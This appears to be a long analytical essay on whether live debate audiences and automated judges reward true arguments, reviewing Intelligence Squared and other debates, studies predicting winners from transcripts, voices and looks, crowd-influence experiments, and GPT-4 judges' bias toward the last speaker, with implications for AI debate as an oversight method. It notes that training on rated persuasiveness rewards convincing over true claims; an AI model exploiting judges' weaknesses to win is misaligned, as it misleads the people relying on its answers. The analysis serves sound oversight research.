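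Participants and reporters explained the 2007 result in ways that mostly matched their sympathies, and nobody appears to have asked the voters why they voted as they did. Schmidt thought the audience had preferred Crichton's and Stott's entertaining stories to his own team's "drier fare". He also regretted telling listeners that the cosmic-ray argument was meant to fool them, which they resented. Antle, who sided with the winners, credited their point that climate policies had definite costs and disputed benefits, and criticised the scientists for appealing to authority. Roberts blamed the scientists for relying on facts and avoiding humour, emotion and morality.

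Most usefully, Schmidt argued that speakers could raise spurious points faster than opponents could rebut them, and that the format left no room to examine any one dispute properly. His criticism is more credible because he had questioned the format before he lost. Two days before the event, in *Global Warming debate* (2007), he asked whether "rhetorical jousting" could clarify science that most listeners would grasp only superficially. His complaint matters for AI debate because its designers hope that an honest debater can defeat a false argument by attacking its weakest step. In a live debate with fixed speaking times, the honest debater may not have time to do this for every false argument.

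### Genetically modified food

Another article in Grist, *Why deniers out debate smart talkers*, calls such debates "almost unwinnable" because rhetoric decides them and scientists are bad at it. A 2014 debate on the motion "Genetically Modify Food" is a counterexample. Robert Fraley, Monsanto's chief technology officer, and Alison Van Eenennaam, a geneticist at the University of California, Davis, argued for the motion. They cited statements by bodies such as the US National Academy of Sciences that genetically engineered plants are safe to eat. Their opponents, Charles Benbrook and Margaret Mellon, replied that there were too few long-term safety studies and that the technology had produced few useful crops.

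About 450 people attended the GMO debate. According to Popular Science's *In A Face-To-Face GMO Debate, The "For" Side Wins*, the audience began with 32 percent for the motion, 30 percent against and 38 percent undecided, and ended with 60 percent for, 31 percent against and 9 percent undecided. The winning side gained 28 points, while winners in the series' previous ten debates gained about 18 on average. This time the audience moved toward the side that scientific bodies supported on safety, and neither side had an advantage from its starting share because the two were nearly equal.

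Van Eenennaam (2024), in *A decade since IQ2 GM food debate*, recalls that the opponents' views "did not change at all" and that the win came from undecided audience members. The totals fit that account but don't prove it, because they would have been the same if 5 percent of the audience had left the opposition and a different 6 percent had joined it.

The winners also seem to have been the better speakers. The science presenter Bill Nye, who was in the audience, told Popular Science that the side for the motion was "much better spoken", although he still thought that five years of testing was too short. In Popular Science's *Are Views On GMOs Changing?*, a reporter found the winners' arguments and delivery clearer and counted eight bursts of spontaneous applause for them and four for their opponents. The more entertaining team had won in 2007 with the weaker science, while the team with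 the better delivery won in 2014 with the stronger science. An audience that responded only to delivery would have produced both results, but so would one that sensibly weighed the costs and benefits of each policy.

An anti-GM group, the Institute for Responsible Technology, also tried to rig the 2014 vote. On the day of the debate, it told its subscribers to vote for the other side first and switch afterwards, as Haro von Mogel (2014) reported in *Watch the Intelligence Squared GMO Debate*. Only votes cast in the hall counted toward the result, so the instructions could do little harm unless subscribers attended in person. The online vote ended 53 to 47 percent in favour of the motion.

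### What the motion says and what voters hear

The wording of a motion can produce a swing even if nobody learns anything about the subject. In 2016 Intelligence Squared US held a debate on the motion "Don't Trust the Promise of Artificial Intelligence". Vice reported that the audience began 30 percent for, 41 percent against and 29 percent undecided, and ended 59 percent for, 30 percent against and 11 percent undecided. The sceptics, Andrew Keen and Jaron Lanier, argued for the motion and won with a net swing of 40 points. In an online poll of 144 people, 60 percent were against the motion.

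An audience member who wrote about the debate for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) remembered that the double negative had confused people. Someone who distrusted AI might have first voted against the motion, thinking this meant voting against AI, and then voted correctly at the end. This explanation is convenient for the losing side, whose speakers included IEET's executive director, James Hughes.

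Confusion also could have helped Keen and Lanier only if people who distrusted AI misread the motion more often than people who trusted it. People who trusted AI could have voted for the motion by mistake too. If both groups misread it at the same rate, their errors would make the first vote look closer than opinion really was, and correcting them would help the side with more genuine support, which in 2016 was the side that lost. Each corrected vote changes the margin by two votes, so the additional misreadings by people who distrusted AI would have to come from 20 percent of the audience to explain the whole 40 points. Confusion could plausibly explain a smaller part of the change. The two climate motions were also negative, and there too equal confusion on both sides would have worked against the eventual winners.

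The word "promise" also made the vote harder to interpret. According to IEET, Keen and Lanier mainly attacked the culture around AI, and Lanier mocked the idea of a Terminator-style takeover. A listener could therefore think AI valuable and safe but still leave distrusting its promise, so the motion's 29-point gain does not measure how much confidence in the technology fell.

Voters can also be slow to notice how far a motion goes. Bryan Caplan gave this explanation for his 2013 defeat on "Let Anyone Take a Job Anywhere". In Bet On It, he challenged anyone who disagreed to name an argument from the other side that a careful reader of the motion wouldn't have found obvious. But people often accept a general statement and reconsider when someone spells out its implications, which debates are largely meant to do. Even if Caplan is right about the cause, some of those voters may have changed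 their minds for a good reason.

Most AI debate experiments avoid the problem of negation because the judge chooses between two stated answers instead of voting for or against a sentence, though vague words in the question can still cause problems.

### A debate about AI and a debate with one

The June 2023 Munk Debate was on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. At the start, 67 percent of the audience agreed and 33 percent disagreed, and 92 percent said the debate might change their minds.

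The voting system failed at the end of the debate, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, first saw a result of 61 to 39 percent in the video. The organisers later published 64 to 36, and Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a swing of −3 percent and a win for the side against the motion. The number of replies is unknown. Even if 1,000 people replied and they were a random sample of the audience, chance alone could shift the result by about 3 points either way. Those who replied may also have differed from those who didn't. For both reasons, the vote is poor evidence that anyone changed their mind.

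It also can't show whether the audience moved toward the truth. The motion concerns the future and sets no threshold for how likely a disaster must be to count as a threat. According to von Wendt's summary, Tegmark put the probability above 10 percent, and LeCun compared it to the chance that an asteroid wipes out humanity. Some of the narrower predictions can be checked later. One commenter on von Wendt's post admired LeCun's forecast that large language models would soon be obsolete, which had not come true by late 2026.

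Viewers also disagreed about who had argued better. Von Wendt, who says he is biased, thought that Bengio and Tegmark had far stronger arguments and that their opponents offered familiar rules of thumb, such as that people have always feared new technology. The same commenter thought that LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points and that Tegmark had attacked straw men. Both had followed the debate closely, and each rated the arguments for his prior belief more highly. The commenter still moved toward Bengio's view, because the other side had told him nothing new.

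IBM's Project Debater, which drew on 400 million articles, lost a 2019 debate on preschool subsidies to Harish Natarajan. Kahn (2019), in *IBM Showcases A.I. That Can Parse Arguments In Cambridge Union Debate*, calls the defeat narrow, although Natarajan's gain of 17 points was about average for an Intelligence Squared winner. His low starting share helped him under the swing rule. The motion has no agreed answer, so the result can't show whether the audience moved toward the truth.

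IBM's training method is more relevant to AI debate. According to Kahn, human reviewers rated more than 30,000 argumentative statements for persuasiveness, and IBM used the ratings to model what persuades listeners. Such training rewards whatever reviewers find convincing, whether or not it is true. In November 2019, IBM used the system at the Cambridge Union to supply opening material to both sides of a debate on whether AI would do more harm than good. At one point the system put an argument about bias on the wrong side. The human speakers then had to develop the case and answer objections. About 52 percent of the 300 people present voted against the motion.

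### Why these cases cannot give a rate

People remember debates for their results. Robert Rosenkranz, whose foundation produced the series, introduced the 2009 sequel by calling the 2007 debate perhaps the most newsworthy the foundation had presented, and he thought the change of opinion was the largest so far. If the correct side won 70 of every 100 debates and commentators wrote only about the upsets, anyone who relied on the commentary would find 30 cases in which the correct side lost and none in which it won.

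On a generous reading, the side backed by science lost the climate debate and won the GM food debate. One win in two is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 1 to 99 percent, so choosing better cases wouldn't help much if there were still only two.

A study that could measure the rate would first ask experts who had not seen the votes to decide whether each motion had a factual answer, which side that answer favoured and how sure they were. They would also record what a well-informed person could have known on the date of the debate, so that later discoveries did not count against the audience. The study would exclude motions that depended mainly on values, which would rule out many well-known debates.

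| Motion | What experts could check | What would remain a matter of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming is not a crisis | Whether warming continues and what causes it | What counts as a crisis |
| Major reductions in carbon emissions are not worth the money | What given cuts cost and how much warming they prevent | How to weigh future harm against present needs |
| Genetically Modify Food | Whether approved crops have harmed people or the environment | How much testing is enough |
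| Don't Trust the Promise of Artificial Intelligence | Whether particular forecasts came true | Which promises the motion means |
| AI research and development poses an existential threat | Whether specific predictions about AI came true | How small a probability still counts as a threat |

For the motions that remained, the researchers would compare the correct side's results with those of its opponents, using transition tables to account for starting support. They would also need ratings of the speakers' delivery from people who did not know the result. Without these ratings, a win for the correct side could mean only that its experts spoke better, as they may have in 2014.

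The existing records might reveal a large advantage for the correct side, but probably not a moderate one, because they include too few debates. If the correct side wins 60 percent of the time, researchers would need about 200 debates for a four-in-five chance of distinguishing that rate from 50 percent. Drutman's analysis of the series covered 119 debates on all subjects, and only a minority of those motions would have a factual answer. If 20 qualified and the correct side won 12, its true win rate could still be anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent.

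The tallies by Hanson, Tabarrok, Drutman and O'Connell sort debates by starting support or by subject. None sorts them by which side was right, though a study that does may exist. Drutman's finding that audiences move most on science and technology therefore doesn't show whether they move toward the evidence or away from it.

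## What transcripts and speaker ratings predict

Several research groups have tried to predict who won Intelligence Squared debates from the transcripts, the speakers' voices and faces, or ratings of their looks. Each study covers dozens of debates, so no single famous upset can dominate the results. But they all predict the audience vote, not whether the winning side was right.

Most of these studies work the same way. The researchers turn each debate into a set of numbers, such as how often each team said "we", and fit a formula that weights those numbers to separate winners from losers. They test the formula by fitting it to all the debates but one, predicting the result of the one left out, and repeating this for every debate. Teams for and against the motion win about equally often, so guessing would be right about half the time. Higher accuracy means that winners and losers differ in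 ways the numbers capture, but those differences may not be why they won.

### Answering the other side's points

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether teams do better by repeating their own case or by engaging with their opponents' case. They first identified each team's talking points from the opening speeches, before the teams had interacted. They compared how often the two teams used each word, adjusting the comparison so that rare words didn't look distinctive by chance. They ignored common words such as "the" and kept each team's 20 most distinctive words. In a debate on the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance", the talking points for the motion included "debt", "boomer" and "college", and those against it included "economy", "volunteer" and "engage".

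They then measured how much each team used these words in each round:

self-coverage = uses of the team's own talking points ÷ all its content words

opponent-coverage = uses of the other team's talking points ÷ all its content words

When the discussion round began, self-coverage fell sharply and opponent-coverage rose. Self-coverage fell a little more for the eventual winners, although a gap that large would appear by chance about 8 percent of the time.

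Winners and losers differed more clearly in how they handled new ideas. Zhang and colleagues count a word as a discussion point if a speaker introduces it during the discussion and the opponents then use it at least twice. Only 3 percent of new words qualify, or about ten per debate. Winners took up more of their opponents' discussion points than losers did, and a gap this large would appear by chance less than 1 percent of the time. In the millennials debate, for example, a millennial speaking against the motion praised their generation as "digital natives". The other team, which went on to win, replied that members of Generation X had founded the companies that made millennials digital natives.

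A team that keeps using its opponents' words might be attacking their ideas or might have lost control of the subject. To find out which, three annotators read 50 discussion points in context. Opponents challenged the point in 26 cases and supported it in 7. Four cases were unclear, and in the other 13 the word referred to different ideas each time. The published figure, that opponents challenged 78 percent of valid points, apparently leaves out the unclear cases as well as those 13. The annotators did not compare winners with losers, so the claim that winners attacked more is a reasonable inference rather than a direct finding.

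Three debates were ties, which left 105 to predict. The best version of the formula, using only these measures of conversational flow, correctly predicted 65 percent of the winners. Laughter and applause predicted 60 percent. The number of words and turns did no better than chance, so winners did not simply talk more. The gap between 65 and 60 percent is about five debates, and the 65 percent has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

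AI debate relies on debaters exposing the flaws in each other's arguments, so it would be encouraging if audiences rewarded teams for trying. But these counts do not show whether the attacks were sound. A team might have a higher count because its opponents' claims were easy to refute, or because it quickly produced misleading replies.

### A hidden strength for each topic

Some subjects may help one side no matter how debaters discuss them. The execution of innocent people, for instance, seems to favour opponents of the death penalty. Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) built a model around this idea in *Winning on the Merits* and applied it to 118 debates, including nearly all of those that Zhang and colleagues had used.

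The model first groups the sentences of each debate into topics, 13.7 on average. A run of sentences by one team on one topic counts as one argument, and a typical debate has about 322 of them. The model then counts language features in each argument, such as pronouns, emotional words, hedges, questions, and words used to answer the opponents on the same topic.

The new element is a hidden label. Every topic is either strong or weak for each team, and the same feature can have a different weight on a strong topic than on a weak one. Nobody tells the model which topics are strong. When it predicts a debate, it searches for the labels that would put each team in the best light. Let h be a set of labels, w the learned weights, and Φ a team's feature counts added up over its arguments. Then

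score(for) = max over h of w · [Φ(for, h) − Φ(against, h)]

score(against) = max over h of w · [Φ(against, h) − Φ(for, h)]

and the model picks the team with the higher score.

Suppose a debate has one topic and the model uses one feature, the number of times a team says "we". Each "we" is worth +2 on a strong topic and −1 on a weak one. The team for the motion says it three times and the team against says it once. The best labels for the team for the motion make the topic strong for it and weak for its opponents, which gives 6 − (−1) = 7. The reverse labels are best for the team against and give 2 − (−3) = 5. Because 7 is greater than 5, the model predicts a win for the motion.

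With the hidden labels, the model correctly predicted the winner of 87 debates (73.7 percent), compared with 78 (66.1 percent) for a standard classifier that used the same language features but no labels. Wang and colleagues conclude that the persuasive effect of an argument's content plays a crucial role in who wins.

The extra nine debates, however, don't establish that content matters apart from style, because they could come from a more flexible way of using style. In the invented case, the model had no information about the topic itself and chose the labels entirely from how often the teams said "we". The real model has many more features and data on which sentences belong together, but it too has to infer the strength of a new topic from the language around it. In the fitted model, strong topics go with "we", negative emotion, and formal and concrete words, while weak topics go with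 "you" and cheerful language.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Training starts from a guess about which topics are strong, and Wang and colleagues tried four kinds of guess, each with and without a rule that no topic can be strong for both teams. Accuracy across these eight versions ranged from 67.8 to 73.7 percent, and the headline figure is the highest. With random starting guesses, the model got 80 or 81 debates right, only two or three more than the classifier without labels. They report no significant difference between the starting guesses, but picking the best of eight results tends to overstate accuracy.

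They also report that 59.5 percent of topics were strong for the winning team and 54.5 percent for the losing team. For this comparison they trained the model on all the debates, including who won each one. A model whose labels are fitted to explain who won is likely to assign more strong topics to winners, even if the labels mean little. The gap is also small, at about two-thirds of a topic per debate. The same caution applies to their finding that winners who changed the subject moved to a strong topic of their own 61.4 percent of the time, compared with 53.6 percent for losers.

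A test with human raters avoids this circularity. Three people who were not shown the results read the arguments on 268 topics from 20 debates and judged whether each topic was strong or weak for each side. Among the topics that made sense to them, they rated 44.4 percent as strong for the eventual winner and 30.1 percent as strong for the loser. All three raters favoured the winners, but they often disagreed about particular topics. Their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

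This is the best evidence in the study that winners had something better to say. The raters could not see the speakers or hear the audience, so stage presence cannot explain their preference. But they read the arguments in the debaters' own words, so good phrasing could have made a topic look strong. A cleaner test would have a neutral writer restate every argument in the same plain style before the raters read it.

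### Attractiveness, negative words and pronouns

Paxton and Dale (2014), in *Leveraging Linguistic Content and Debater Traits to Predict Debate Outcomes*, studied speakers' looks as well as their language. They collected 48 debates with 229 speakers and had students rate a small headshot of each speaker for attractiveness from 1 to 5. Each photo's score was the average of more than 90 ratings. A program counted negative emotion words (such as "hate" and "worried"), personal pronouns, and hedges (such as "maybe").

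Attractive speakers for the motion tended to win, while attractive speakers against it tended to lose. Paxton and Dale had expected attractive speakers to do better on both sides. When either team used negative language often, the side against the motion tended to win. Hedging made no clear difference. Paxton and Dale suggest that audiences hold the two sides to different standards. They consider the labels "for" and "against" arbitrary, because the organisers could have worded any motion the other way round.

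The organisers did not assign the "for" and "against" labels at random, though the labels themselves may be arbitrary. If they tend to choose motions that challenge accepted opinion, the team for the motion will usually have to argue against that opinion while its opponents defend it. The finding on negative language may also have a simpler explanation. Both teams will use more negative words in a debate about terrorism than in one about college football, so the counts may partly reflect which subjects the side against the motion tends to win.

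A more serious weakness is the unit of analysis. Paxton and Dale analysed more than 6,000 speaking turns, but all the turns in a debate share one result. Their models allowed for random differences between turns but not between debates or speakers, so they treated the roughly 125 turns in each debate as independent evidence about who wins. In the worst case, this makes the standard errors too small by a factor of √125, or about 11. A coefficient that appears to be 3.3 standard errors from zero (p = 0.001) would then be only 0.3 standard errors away and could easily be noise.

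The results also changed with the outcome measure. The coefficient for attractiveness by side was 0.12 in the model that predicted the winner and −0.06 in the model that predicted the difference in vote swings. Frequent pronoun use was associated with winning in the first model and with losing in the second. Paxton and Dale describe the two sets of results as very similar, but an effect that changes direction between two versions of the same outcome is not reliable.

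Using one row per debate and comparing the two teams' averages would have avoided the inflated sample. With only 48 debates, though, a correlation would have had to be about 0.4 or more to have a four-in-five chance of reaching significance. The correlation with looks is probably weaker than that, and randomised experiments are a better way to test whether looks matter.

### Voices and faces

A debater's voice may be a better predictor of winning than their choice of words. In *A Multimodal Predictive Model of Successful Debaters*, Brilman and Scherer analysed the opening and closing speeches of 120 speakers in 30 debates. Winners had a pitch range about 17 percent wider than that of losers. They also used more personal pronouns and showed less joy on their faces. Brilman and Scherer suggest that a serious speaker may seem more professional.

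However, they compared winners and losers on 119 features and reported about 18 differences significant at the 5 percent level. Chance alone would produce about six if none of the features were related to winning. The number of false positives could be higher, because they counted each speaker's opening and closing speeches separately and teammates always share a result.

Brilman and Scherer's classifier correctly predicted whether a speaker was on the winning team about two-thirds of the time from voice alone. Adding faces and word categories raised accuracy to 76 percent for speakers and 85 percent for whole debates. To get the 85 percent, they counted 22 debates where the classifier predicted the right winner as correct, 1 where it predicted the wrong winner as incorrect, and 7 where it had no clear winner as half right. They had also left out the six closest debates they collected, which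 would have been the hardest to predict.

A later test gave a more modest result. *M2P2* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a system could tell if a one-minute clip showed a member of the winning team, using 852 clips from 58 debates. Its new system was right 63.9 percent of the time, and Brilman and Scherer's method, re-run on the same clips, was right 61.4 percent. A one-minute clip contains less information than whole speeches do, but both systems also received the starting vote, which can help predict the winner without any information about how anyone spoke.

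Bai and colleagues also studied *Qipashuo*, a Chinese television show on which 100 audience members can change their votes after each speaker, so the effect of a single speech can be measured. The system's typical error was about 10 votes using words, voice and face together, 13 using the words or the voice alone, and 14 using the face alone. Words were slightly the best single source. They were the weakest in Brilman and Scherer's study, perhaps because that study only counted broad categories of words. Delivery matters with expert judges too. Sen, Naven and colleagues (2021) found that face, voice and text together best predicted the scores such judges gave to 717 speeches at a North American student championship.

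| Study | Debates | Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 105 | Number of words and turns | About chance |
| Zhang and colleagues | 105 | Laughter and applause | 60% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 105 | Conversational flow | 65% |
| Wang and colleagues | 118 | Language features | 66% |
| Wang and colleagues | 118 | Language features with hidden topic strengths | 68–74% |
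| Brilman and Scherer | 30, without the closest | Voice, face and word categories | 85%, counting ties as half right |
| Bai and colleagues | 58 | Voice, face, words and starting vote | 64% of one-minute clips |

These percentages don't show which causes of winning matter most, because the studies used different debates and different amounts of speech, and a confident speaker with a lively voice may also have prepared better arguments. Even similar methods can give different results on nearly the same debates. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple count of each word predicted no better than chance, while Wang and colleagues got 63.6 percent from single words and word pairs.

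### Language models as judges of the same debates

A language model can read a whole debate transcript and name a winner without anyone choosing features for it. Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, mainly on written debates from debate.org, where users had voted on which side argued more convincingly. GPT-4 agreed with the users' verdict in 86 percent of 1,500 debates. On a set of 75, it agreed in 84 percent, while two of the researchers, judging alone, agreed in 77 and 79 percent.

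A model can agree with the crowd without judging well, and GPT-4's verdicts depended partly on which side spoke last, which is irrelevant to the merits. Liu and colleagues built a balanced set in which each side had won half of the debates it closed and half of those it did not. GPT-4 chose the side for the motion in 55 percent of the debates that side closed and 45 percent of the others. The effect was much larger for GPT-3.5, at 61 and 33 percent.

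Liu and colleagues then gave GPT-4 a balanced sample of 52 Intelligence Squared debates and found the same preference for the side that spoke last. GPT-4 also favoured whichever side the instructions listed second, and it preferred a side labelled "B" to one labelled "A". Researchers can cancel out these last two biases by swapping the labels and listing order and averaging the verdicts, but they can't swap the speeches in a finished debate as easily, because later speeches respond to earlier ones. Both models date from 2023, and Liu and colleagues expected that later models might not share these biases.

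### Are debates won on the merits?

Like Wang and colleagues, Kock, Jørgensen and Rørbech (1998) give a hopeful answer. Their *Rhetoric That Shifts Votes* studied 37 debates that Danish television broadcast between 1975 and 1985. In each, two debaters questioned witnesses in front of about 100 people chosen at random from the town of Silkeborg, who voted near the beginning and again at the end. Kock and colleagues concluded that these audiences voted for "evidence and thoughtful reasoning".

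Some of their results support this. Debaters who built their closing speech around one main reason won 11 debates and lost 3 against those who did not. Debaters who spelled out the limits of their claim won 12 and lost 3. Debaters who relied on abstract principles lost all 8 debates against opponents who did not. The side that got more laughs won 6 debates and lost 14. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that winning teams got more laughter during the discussion.

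Other results fit less well. Teams that used far more statistics than their opponents won 4 debates and lost 7. Debaters who ended a witness's questioning on their own point won 19 and lost 2, and those with an intense gaze won all 11. A skilled debater could control both the end of the questioning and their gaze while defending a false claim.

The researchers also knew who had won when they assessed the debaters' qualities, a risk they acknowledge. This could have affected one of their results. The 22 debaters who devoted a witness's whole testimony to one first-hand example did not do significantly better than others. After the researchers removed the examples they considered irrelevant or trivial, the remaining debaters won 9 debates and lost 2. This may show that good examples persuade people, but knowing that an example failed also makes it easier to judge it weak.

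Even perfect coding would not distinguish persuasive arguments from true ones, because Wang and colleagues' model uses nothing outside the debate to test a claim. In a debate on the death penalty, a speaker said that 4.1 percent of people convicted in capital cases were innocent. Nearly every feature in the model would have been the same if the speaker had said 41 percent. Wang and colleagues also call a topic "strong" if it helps a team win, so saying that strong topics win debates is nearly circular.

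Two opposing arguments can also both be strong and true. In a debate on admitting Syrian refugees to the United States, one side said that eight out of ten Syrians resettled by its organisation had found work within six months. The other said that resettling a family there cost about 13 times as much as resettling it closer to home. The model labelled the topic strong for both teams, as it did for 31 percent of all topics. Both figures could be correct, and a listener's choice between the two sides would still depend on how much they care about cost.

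Zhang and colleagues included all but one of the American debates from September 2006 to September 2015, so their data very probably contain the debates on global warming and genetically modified food. The team that won the 2007 global warming debate made false claims about temperature, while the team that won the 2014 debate on genetically modified food had the support of scientific bodies on safety. A formula that learns from the votes uses both teams as examples of how to win.

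Researchers could learn more from the transcripts by checking individual claims instead of whole motions. The informative cases would be false claims that persuade audiences and true claims that don't. Wang and colleagues' 118 debates contain about 1,600 topics, enough to compare true and false claims, but they would still provide only 118 results to explain.

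## Experiments on appearance, speaking order and crowd reactions

In a recorded debate, the winning team may have had the more attractive speakers, the friendlier crowd, the last word and the better case all at once. Experimenters can separate these causes by showing the same debate to randomly assigned groups and changing one thing for each. Most of these experiments use election debates, where people judge the candidates as well as the arguments. Hardly any use a question with a known right answer, so they mainly show how far a cause can move people, and only occasionally whether it moves them in a good direction.

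### Looks and charisma

People can pick election winners more often than chance after watching a few seconds of silent video. In *Thin-Slice Forecasts of Gubernatorial Elections*, Benjamin and Shapiro (2009) showed 264 students, nearly all from Harvard, silent ten-second clips of the two main candidates in debates for US state governor. They discarded the answers of anyone who recognised a candidate. Across 58 elections, an average of 58 percent of the students picked the candidate who had won. Their guesses accounted for 22 percent of the variation in vote shares, while growth in state incomes accounted for less than 6 percent. Only 53 percent could tell which candidate was the Democrat, about what guessing would produce, so the students were not picking up the candidates' politics.

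This does not show that candidates' looks win votes, because appearance was not randomly assigned. A strong candidate may both attract more money and come across better on film. When Benjamin and Shapiro accounted for incumbency, campaign spending and each party's past results in the state, the link between the students' guesses and the vote shrank by slightly more than half. They regard their results as only suggestive evidence that appeal affects votes.

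The first round of sessions, which covered 33 elections, was a true experiment. The computer randomly played some clips silently, some with full sound and some with muffled sound that conveyed tone of voice but no intelligible words. With full sound, students got better at identifying the Democrat (58 percent, up from 52), but they picked the winner only 53 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for both silent and muffled clips. That four-point drop may be due to chance. Students were much more confident in their predictions when they could hear the words. However, they were predicting other people's votes rather than judging arguments, and the ten-second clips were too short to contain an argument.

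The Conversation's *What people say today about the first televised presidential debate* (2024) argues that the first reactions to the 1960 debate between John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon don't match the best-known story about looks in a debate. In that story, Nixon's sweaty, haggard appearance on television cost him the debate and perhaps the presidency. Comparing radio listeners with television viewers can't settle the matter, because the two audiences differed in many ways.

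Druckman (2003), in *The Power of Television Images*, randomly assigned people to watch a recording of the 1960 Kennedy–Nixon debate or listen to its soundtrack. Those who watched judged Kennedy's performance more favourably, relied more on their impressions of the candidates' personalities, and learned more from the debate. The pictures therefore added an influence unrelated to the arguments, but they also helped people take the arguments in. The experiment took place about forty years after the debate, and Kennedy's later fame may have affected how people judged his appearance, so the effect in 1960 could have been smaller or larger.

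A much larger experiment tested charisma and policy information separately. Bidwell, Casey and Glennerster (2018), in *Debates*, worked with a media organisation that filmed debates between parliamentary candidates in Sierra Leone before the 2012 election. About 70 percent of adults there could not read, and fewer than one household in ten had a television, so most voters knew little about the candidates. In 40 polling areas, the researchers randomly assigned people to watch or hear different material privately on a tablet, with about 400 people in each group:

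| Material | Effect on political knowledge (standard deviations) | Effect on choosing a candidate who shared the voter's policy views |
|---|---|---|
| Full debate, about 45 minutes | 0.135 | 0.080 |
| Short clip of the candidates chatting about family and hobbies | 0.042 | None detectable |
| Audio summary of their policies and qualifications | 0.111 | None detectable |

People learned nearly as much from the audio summary as from the debate, but only the debate led them to choose candidates whose policies matched their own views. The debate was also the only material that seemed to win votes for the candidate who debated best, though the evidence for this is weak, with an estimate 1.45 standard errors from zero. The clip of candidates chatting had no detectable effect on votes.

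Bidwell and colleagues conclude that voters need both policy and personality before they change their choice. That fits the results, but the debate, unlike the audio summary, also let voters hear the candidates' own words and rival answers to the same question one after another. Playing the debate's soundtrack without pictures would have tested the role of personality more directly. In these results, personality without argument moved few votes, even among people who had little other information.

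Shared policy views are the closest this research comes to a measure of accuracy, because a voter who picks a like-minded candidate has in one sense chosen correctly. However, some voters may have adopted the views of a candidate they already liked. The researchers wanted to separate the two explanations but could not, because they had not recorded the control group's policy views beforehand.

### Other people's reactions

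Bidwell and colleagues also screened the debates for crowds of a couple of hundred people at 112 polling centres, chosen at random from 224. The screenings added 3.5 percentage points (standard error 1.6) to the official vote share of the candidate whom a panel of experts had rated best. These candidates were mostly local favourites who won 62 percent of the vote even without a screening, so few voters were left to convert. In the subsample where audiences thought the local underdog had debated better, the underdog gained 19 points, though with a standard error of 11.

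People who attended a screening learned about two and a half times as much as people who watched the same film alone, but the effect on votes for the best debater was the same. Watching in a group seems to have helped people learn without further swaying their votes. This comparison is less controlled than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign places to public or private viewing, and the crowds saw the film twice, once with a translation.

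Watching with others has a stronger effect when they show which side they favour. Fein, Goethals and Kugler (2007) tested this in four experiments in *Social Influence on Political Judgments*. In the first two, some people saw an intact presidential debate, while others saw it without the one-liners or without the audience's reaction to them. In one of these, according to HuffPost's *When Professional Wrestling Meets Presidential Debate*, students who heard the crowd respond to Ronald Reagan's jokes against Walter Mondale were more impressed with him than students who heard only the jokes. In the third experiment, people saw a graph that supposedly showed how their fellow viewers were reacting. In the fourth, the researchers planted students in the room to react enthusiastically to one candidate during the last debate of a live campaign. All four experiments produced large shifts in judgments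 of who had performed well.

Crowd noise mixes several signals, however. Stewart, Dye and Senior (2024), in *Laughter and effective presidential leadership*, point out that Fein's team did not separate laughter from applause or from the moderator's own response to Reagan. A preprint of the paper reports that removing only the strong laughter made Reagan seem less warm but no less competent. If that holds generally, laughter mostly makes a speaker more likeable, and applause or other signs of agreement may do more to make the speaker seem right.

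The clearest figures come from an experiment with a false graph of viewers' reactions. Broadcasters sometimes show a moving line, known as the worm, during a debate to track the average reaction of a small panel of undecided voters. Davis, Bowers and Memon (2011), in *Social Influence in Televised Election Debates*, randomly split 150 students between two lecture theatres to watch the live broadcast of the last debate before the 2010 British election. One of the researchers controlled the worm by hand from his office, and a computer distorted it to favour Gordon Brown in one room and Nick Clegg in the other. When the favoured candidate spoke, the line rose 25 percent more steeply than the undistorted version and fell 25 percent less steeply. When anyone else spoke, the computer did the reverse. Afterwards the students said who had won, setting aside their party preferences.

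| | Brown won | Clegg won | Cameron won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm favouring Brown | 47% | 35% | 13% |
| Worm favouring Clegg | 9% | 79% | 4% |

Larger polls judged David Cameron the winner, but he did badly in both rooms, where the worm was biased against him. The students' choice of prime minister also shifted in line with the worm, including among those who had named a preference beforehand. Their prior preference was still the best predictor of who they thought had won.

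Being aware of the worm's bias did little to protect the students from its influence. Only 13 percent said they were sure that someone had manipulated the worm, and the pattern stayed the same when everyone who suspected manipulation was excluded. The worm also influenced students who said they disagreed with it. Its effect did not depend on which candidate they thought it had favoured, which suggests that they could not simply have corrected for it.

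Davis and colleagues do not address one weakness of the experiment, which is that each group sat together in one room, so a few loud supporters of Brown in one theatre could have influenced everyone there. The statistical tests treat all 150 students as independent, which gives the 38-point gap in the share naming Brown a standard error of about 7 points. If sharing a room created a correlation of 0.05 between any two students' verdicts, the standard error would be about 14 points, and the gap would still be hard to explain by chance. With a correlation of 0.1, its statistical significance would be borderline. The result is probably real, but its size is less certain than the tests imply.

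Other people's negative reactions may also lower ratings of a performance more than positive reactions raise them. Davis and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with clips from the German version of the television talent show *Pop Idol*. A negative graph lowered viewers' ratings of the singers, but a positive one did not raise them above those given with a neutral graph.

Following the crowd can be reasonable. Suppose each of 21 people has a 60 percent chance of judging a question correctly, and they judge independently. Their majority will be right about 83 percent of the time, so a person who is also right only 60 percent of the time should defer to it. The trouble in a debate hall is that the listeners aren't independent, because each of them has heard the others laugh and clap. If any two votes in a hall have a correlation ρ, then n votes carry about as much information as

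n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 400 voters and a correlation of 0.05, that is only about 19. Nobody has measured the correlation at Intelligence Squared debates, where people vote privately but react aloud for more than an hour. Even a small one would mean that a large swing in a single hall is much weaker evidence about human judgment than the number of voters suggests.

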